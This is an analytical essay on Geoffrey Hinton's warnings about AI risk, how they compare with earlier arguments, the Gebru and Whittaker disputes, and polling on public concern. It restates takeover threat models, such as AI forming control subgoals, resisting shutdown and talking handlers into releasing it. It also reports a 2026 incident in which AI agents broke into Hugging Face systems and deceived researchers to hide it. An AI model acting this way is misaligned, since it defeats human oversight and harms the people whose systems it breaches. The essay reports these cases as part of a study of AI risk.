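Hinton began with the advantage that digital minds have over people. Copies of a network can pool what each learns by passing on changes to their connection strengths. People can't do this because each brain is wired differently, so the connection strengths in one person's brain would be useless to another person.

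Bostrom had published both halves of this contrast. In 2003 he noted that artificial minds are easy to copy. In *Superintelligence* he listed "memory sharing" among the advantages of digital minds and imagined a billion copies of a program regularly synchronising their databases, so that every copy had what any of them had learned in the past hour. He also doubted that people could transfer large amounts of knowledge directly between brains, since each brain stores it in its own way. But Bostrom was describing future machines, whereas Hinton was describing a technique that engineers already used to train networks, and Hinton gave the point much more weight.

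His next premise was that an effective system must be able to form subgoals. Someone in Europe who wants to get back to the United States first needs to reach an airport, and an AI would break up a large task in the same way. Hinton said that more control helps with almost any goal, so an AI would soon make control a subgoal and try to stop people from interfering. This is Omohundro's 2008 argument, with "control" covering both resources and protection from shutdown. Hinton also used a chess computer to show that a machine can try to win without having an ego.

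Finally, Hinton said that nobody knew how to give machines goals that would ensure they never wanted to take over, and that disconnecting them from the outside world would not help, because they could persuade people to do things for them. Bostrom had said in 2003 that a machine confined to a text interface might talk its handlers into releasing it, and Yudkowsky's work had centred on the unsolved problem of giving machines friendly goals. Hinton did not mention Russell's remedy in the programme. He said, "I have no advice," and contrasted AI with climate change, where people at least know what the solution looks like.

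Hinton therefore added little to the structure of the argument. He contributed expert testimony that real neural networks had the advantages Bostrom had imagined, and that the danger might be close. Both points mattered because many researchers had dismissed the danger as too distant to worry about.

Hinton was still arguing from subgoals in September 2026, but by then he could cite incidents. Ma reports his example of an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system might decide to get rid of people, he said, while a really smart one would realise that people didn't mean that. But understanding what people mean doesn't make a system safe if it mainly cares about achieving the goal it has. Hinton pointed to an attack that July in which AI agents, told to find a way to exploit a software flaw, broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The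 agents worked together and deceived human researchers to hide what they had done. Omohundro had predicted in 2008 that a chess robot would try to break into other machines. The attack makes it harder to claim that AI systems never form harmful subgoals, though it does not prove that they will seek control in general.

### Insiders who spoke before him

Turing and Good might count as AI insiders, although they wrote before the field was well established. Even if the term covers only people who made their careers in AI research, Hinton was not the first. Russell and Peter Norvig wrote the field's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. Its third edition came out in 2010, thirteen years before Hinton left Google, and listed the end of the human race among the possible results of success in AI. It also credited a version of the Riemann hypothesis example to Marvin Minsky,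 a founder of the field who had built an early neural-network machine and won the Turing Award in 1969. Russell later argued the case in lectures, interviews and his own book.

Hinton signed an open letter dated January 2015. The letter came out of a meeting in Puerto Rico, where Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, had brought AI researchers together with people worried about long-term risks. More than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed by 11 January, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk. They included Russell, Norvig, Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the three founders of the AI company DeepMind. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Open Letter* also lists Hinton, Bengio and LeCun. By the time a magazine printed the letter as *Research Priorities for Robust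 and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), nearly 7,000 people had signed.

Not all the signatories were warning of catastrophe. The letter called research on making AI "robust and beneficial" important and timely. Its companion document, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015), discussed gaining unprecedented benefits while "avoiding potential pitfalls". A researcher could agree with that and still think superintelligence was a fantasy. LeCun signed and later became a leading critic of such fears, and Hinton signed although he did not expect AI for decades. Still, the letter shows that leading researchers considered AI safety a respectable subject eight years before Hinton's resignation.

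A survey gives a better idea of what researchers believed. In the summer of 2022, the research group AI Impacts asked about 4,300 people who had published at two major machine-learning conferences how likely it was that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". Only 738 of them, about 17 percent, replied. Their median answer was 5 percent, the same as in a similar survey in 2016. Nearly half put the chance at 10 percent or more, while a quarter put it at zero. People who worried about the subject may have been more willing to answer, and the question covered any extremely bad outcome, whatever its cause. Still, hundreds of working researchers saw a real chance of extinction or something comparable before Hinton spoke out, and few of them had said so in public.

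Bengio then signed a stronger public statement, the pause letter dated 22 March 2023, as did Russell. The letter applied to systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, and included the question "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" CBS released its interview with Hinton three days after the date on the letter. Bengio's views, like Hinton's, had changed a lot since 2015.

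Hinton does, however, seem to have been the first of the three 2018 Turing Award winners to argue at length in public that AI might soon escape human control. Bengio, another of the three, published a detailed account of how that could happen, "How Rogue AIs May Arise", on 22 May 2023, three weeks after the Times story.

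## Warnings about present harms, and what the public took from the story

Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee and the president of the organisation behind the messaging app Signal, wrote on Twitter that Hinton's warning in May 2023 was "not new or novel". She wrote that women "rang the AI alarm years ago" and that Google pushed them out for it, naming Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and herself. Thalen, in *Google’s ex-AI chief praised for speaking out*, quotes another user who thought Hinton's concerns were "the very same" ones Gebru had lost her job over. Some of his concerns were the same as Gebru's, but his main one was not.

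### What Gebru and Mitchell warned of

Warnings of harm from intelligent machines, broadly defined, go back at least to 1949, when Wiener wrote to the head of the American car workers' union that automatic factories would cause mass unemployment. Evidence of harm from AI systems already in use came much later, some of the best known from Gebru and her colleagues.

Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023) tells how Joy Buolamwini, as a student, noticed that face-detection software often missed her dark-skinned face but worked when she put on a white mask. She and Gebru then tested programs that classify faces as male or female. The programs misclassified up to 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women, but only 0.8 percent of white men. One reason was that the programs' makers had trained them on too few dark faces.

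Gebru later joined Google, where she and Mitchell led a team on the ethics of AI. The linguist Emily Bender, Gebru, Mitchell and others wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), which asked whether language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn to predict text, could be too big. Mitchell signed it "Shmargaret Shmitchell". In 2019 a leading model had 340 million adjustable connection strengths, and a year later GPT-3 had 175 billion. The paper began with the energy needed for models of this size. By one estimate, training even a single small model used as much energy as a flight across the United States. The people who suffer most from climate change are often those whose languages the models serve worst.

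Bender and colleagues also worried about the text used to train models. Companies collect it from the internet, where some groups write far more than others, so models learn those groups' prejudices. When people publish what a model produces, the prejudices spread to readers and into the text used to train the next model. Filtering out offensive words does not solve the problem, because it also removes text by minorities who have reclaimed some of those words.

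"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also warned that people read meaning into any fluent text. It argued that a language model strings words together according to probability, "without any reference to meaning", like a parrot, but that readers may still trust the result. It described how Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them". It also warned that "bad actors" could deliberately misuse the models. Extremists, for example, could easily fill a message board with invented supporters to make a recruit feel part of a large group.

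Bender and colleagues had therefore described the flood of false text, and used the phrase "bad actors", two years before Hinton spoke to the Times. They did not warn about loss of control, and their paper even gives a reason to doubt it, since a program that understands nothing seems unlikely to outwit people. Hinton changed his mind partly because a model's explanation of a joke convinced him that it did understand. Models have since solved new mathematical problems, which makes the parrot comparison harder to defend than it was in 2021. But most of the harms that Bender and colleagues listed do not depend on the comparison, because a model that understands what it reads can still pick up prejudices, leak private data and write propaganda.

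### How they left Google

Gebru and Google disagree about how her job ended. In November 2020, a Google vice-president told her to withdraw the paper or remove Google employees' names from it. Gebru told MIT Technology Review that she spent Thanksgiving writing a six-page reply and received only a request to confirm that she had complied. She then offered to remove her name if Google met certain conditions, such as telling her who had reviewed the paper, and said that otherwise she would consider resigning. She also emailed colleagues, accusing the company of "silencing marginalized voices". The next day she learned that she no longer worked there.

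Gebru says Google fired her, while Google says it accepted her resignation. Jeff Dean, its head of AI, said the paper "surveyed valid concerns" but "ignored too much relevant research". Gebru replied that it had 128 citations and that her team had sent drafts to many of the people it cited, including some likely to disagree. By mid-December, more than 2,600 Google employees had signed a petition condemning her dismissal. Dean apologised in 2021 for how the company had handled her exit, but Google never released the results of its investigation.

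Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021. Thalen writes that she had warned of ethical problems with the technology, while Google said at the time that she had broken its code of conduct and security policies by taking confidential documents out of the company. Whittaker had left in 2019, after organising employees against Project Maven, a contract to build image-recognition software for military drones. She says Google forced her out, but the company says she chose to leave.

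### Who deserves credit, and which danger is worse

In May 2023, Jake Tapper of CNN asked Hinton about Gebru's case. Hinton said her ideas "aren't as existentially serious" as the prospect of machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over. Rolling Stone later asked whether he stood by this. He answered that being replaced by smarter machines was "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination", though he said bias was happening now and people needed to confront it urgently. He also said he had not defended Gebru in 2020 because he had had no dealings with her at Google and colleagues he trusted disagreed about the case.

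Whittaker was scathing about Hinton in Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*. She described his interviews as an "autumn-years redemption tour" by a man who had not shown up when younger colleagues were taking real risks. She thought it notable whose concerns people ignored and whose they accepted because they were "hearing it from the father". In response to his answer on CNN, she said that biased systems did threaten the existence of the people they harmed, and that Hinton meant only that they did not threaten his.

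This argument mixes two disputes, one about credit and one about which danger is worse. Whittaker has a strong case on credit. She, Gebru and Mitchell criticised Google's work while Google still paid their salaries, whereas Hinton waited until he had left and told CNN that this made speaking out easier. Their warnings about present harms also came years before his. But who spoke first doesn't settle which danger is worse. Hinton could be right that a machine takeover would be worse than discrimination and still owe the women more support than he gave them.

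The second dispute is mainly about probability. Almost everyone would agree that extinction is worse than a biased hiring program, but Whittaker does not think extinction by AI is a serious possibility. She told Fast Company that there was no evidence of a "spark of consciousness" in large models and that people could still unplug the servers. Her first point misses Hinton's argument, which depends on a machine pursuing subgoals, not on its being conscious. He disputes the second because he expects such a machine to talk people out of unplugging it. Whittaker's other objection holds whichever of them is right about that. A handful of corporations decide what AI systems do and whom they serve, and she thinks talk of a machine takeover draws attention away from them.

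### Hawking, Musk and Hinton's standing

Hinton was not the first to reach a wide audience with a warning of extinction either. In October 2014 Elon Musk said at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat" and compared building it to "summoning the demon". That December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". Both remarks made news around the world, and early in 2015 Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research on AI safety.

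Four months after Hawking's interview, Monmouth University in New Jersey polled Americans about the danger, and 44 percent said they were worried. In the poll's report, Richard Scherl, a computer scientist at the university, offered the reassurance that there was still "a huge gap" between what machines could do and human-level intelligence. Researchers could say this more easily to Musk and Hawking, neither of whom worked in AI, than to Hinton, who had helped to invent the technology and until recently had thought the same.

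Hinton's reputation mattered again on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk. It said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and Hinton's name came first. The statement went much further than the open letter he had signed in 2015. Rolling Stone wrote that the Times story about him "accelerated the trend" of powerful men in the industry speaking out. That is plausible, but Bengio and Russell had already signed the pause letter in March, and the statement might well have appeared without Hinton.

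Politicians took up the subject in the same months. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how the public debates risk, notes that the question was discussed at the White House and 10 Downing Street before Britain held its AI Safety Summit that November. Hinton was only one of the people advising officials there.

Later reports sometimes say that Hinton "has long warned" about AI. By 2026 he had been warning about it for three years, so the phrase is fair, but readers who know how long he has studied neural networks may take it to mean decades.

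### What the polls show

If Hinton's resignation changed public opinion, people should have answered the same poll questions differently before and after it. The Monmouth University Poll (2023) repeated its 2015 question in January 2023 and found that the share of people who were worried had risen from 44 to 55 percent. Sampling error would not easily explain that rise, which came before Hinton had spoken publicly about extinction. People who had heard a lot about AI were about as worried as people who had heard little or nothing, so news coverage may not have been the main cause.

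YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 Americans a similar question on 3 April 2023, four weeks before Hinton left Google, and again in November. The table shows these results alongside later ones, including a Quinnipiac University poll that Roser (2026) reports in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*.

| Date | Pollster | Very or somewhat worried or concerned that AI could end or threaten human existence |
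|---|---|---|
| April 2015 | Monmouth University Poll | 44% |
| January 2023 | Monmouth University Poll | 55% |
| April 2023 | YouGov | 46% |
| November 2023 | YouGov | 43% |
| March 2025 | YouGov | 37% |
| June 2025 | YouGov | 43% |
| September 2026 | Quinnipiac, in Roser | 73% |

YouGov asked whether AI "will cause" the end of the human race, while Monmouth and Quinnipiac asked whether it could threaten human existence or survival, which is easier to agree with. So only results from the same pollster are safe to compare, and YouGov's show no rise across May 2023. The pause letter had come out less than two weeks before the April poll, and CBS had already broadcast its interview with Hinton, so concern may have been unusually high by then. Even so, if his resignation alarmed large numbers of people, the effect had gone by November.

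YouGov recruits its respondents from people who sign up to take surveys, and Roser leaves such polls out of his comparison because they can be badly biased. The bias matters less for a trend than for a single figure if it stays about the same. The answers are also not very firm, since naming a cause of extinction seems to make people more worried about it. In a second April poll, YouGov found that 66 percent of Americans were concerned about nuclear weapons ending the human race and 25 percent about an alien invasion doing so. Only 43 percent were concerned about human extinction in general, fewer than for several of the specific causes.

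Answers to a different question did jump in 2023. Pew Research Center asks Americans how they feel about the growing use of AI in daily life. The share more concerned than excited rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent in August 2023, according to its *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Hinton resigned during those eight months, but the same period included the spread of ChatGPT, the release of GPT-4, the pause letter and the Statement on AI Risk. Polls taken only at the start and end of that period can't separate the effects of these events. The most likely main cause is ChatGPT, because tens of millions of people used it themselves and the question was about daily life. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) similarly attributes the growth of concern about existential risk in the wider debate to the interest and investment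 that ChatGPT brought.

Pew's figure has hardly moved since. It was 52 percent again in June 2026, when only 9 percent were more excited than concerned. Gallup (2026), by contrast, found that the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025, then rose to 39 percent in 2026. In the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the share who thought AI did more harm than good in their day-to-day lives rose from 44 to 55 percent between April 2025 and March 2026, and the share who expected it to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56 to 70 percent.

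By autumn 2026, the public was uneasy about AI. Roser compared five surveys that used random samples and found more negative than positive views of AI in every one. In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research group NORC, 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). Hinton may have contributed to this unease through three years of interviews, but the timing gives little support to the idea that his resignation created it. Some pessimism also began long before he became a public figure. In a 1987 poll, 39 percent of Americans expected AI to do society more harm than good, and in January 2023 Monmouth found 41 percent.

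### Whether fear of extinction crowds out other concerns

Whittaker's charge that Hinton was distracting people had influential support. In June 2023 the editors of the journal Nature urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Two political scientists at the University of Zurich tested part of the claim that such talk distracts people from present risks.

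Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second 1,500 there and 1,500 in Britain, and the third 4,800 in the United States. Participants were assigned to one of four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions, one group about AI's existential risks, one about its immediate harms and one about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that they would differ in subject but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were and how much they would matter.

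Reading about existential risks made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. It did not consistently make them less worried about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they rated AI as slightly more capable of causing those too. The best evidence for the distraction theory came from the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result fell narrowly short of statistical significance once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. People in all the groups in that experiment thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

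The experiments are good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, so that fear of extinction leaves less for bias or job losses. But participants read a few headlines once and answered straight away, whereas the public heard about Hinton for months. Critics such as Whittaker were also concerned about institutions, which have limited money and time. A government that sets up an office to study extinction may have less to spend on investigating biased software, even if voters care about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people come to see AI as human, makes the same reservation about funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

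Hoes and Gilardi varied the danger that people read about, not the person giving the warning. Their results therefore cannot show whether readers find a warning of extinction more believable from Hinton than from Musk or a philosopher.
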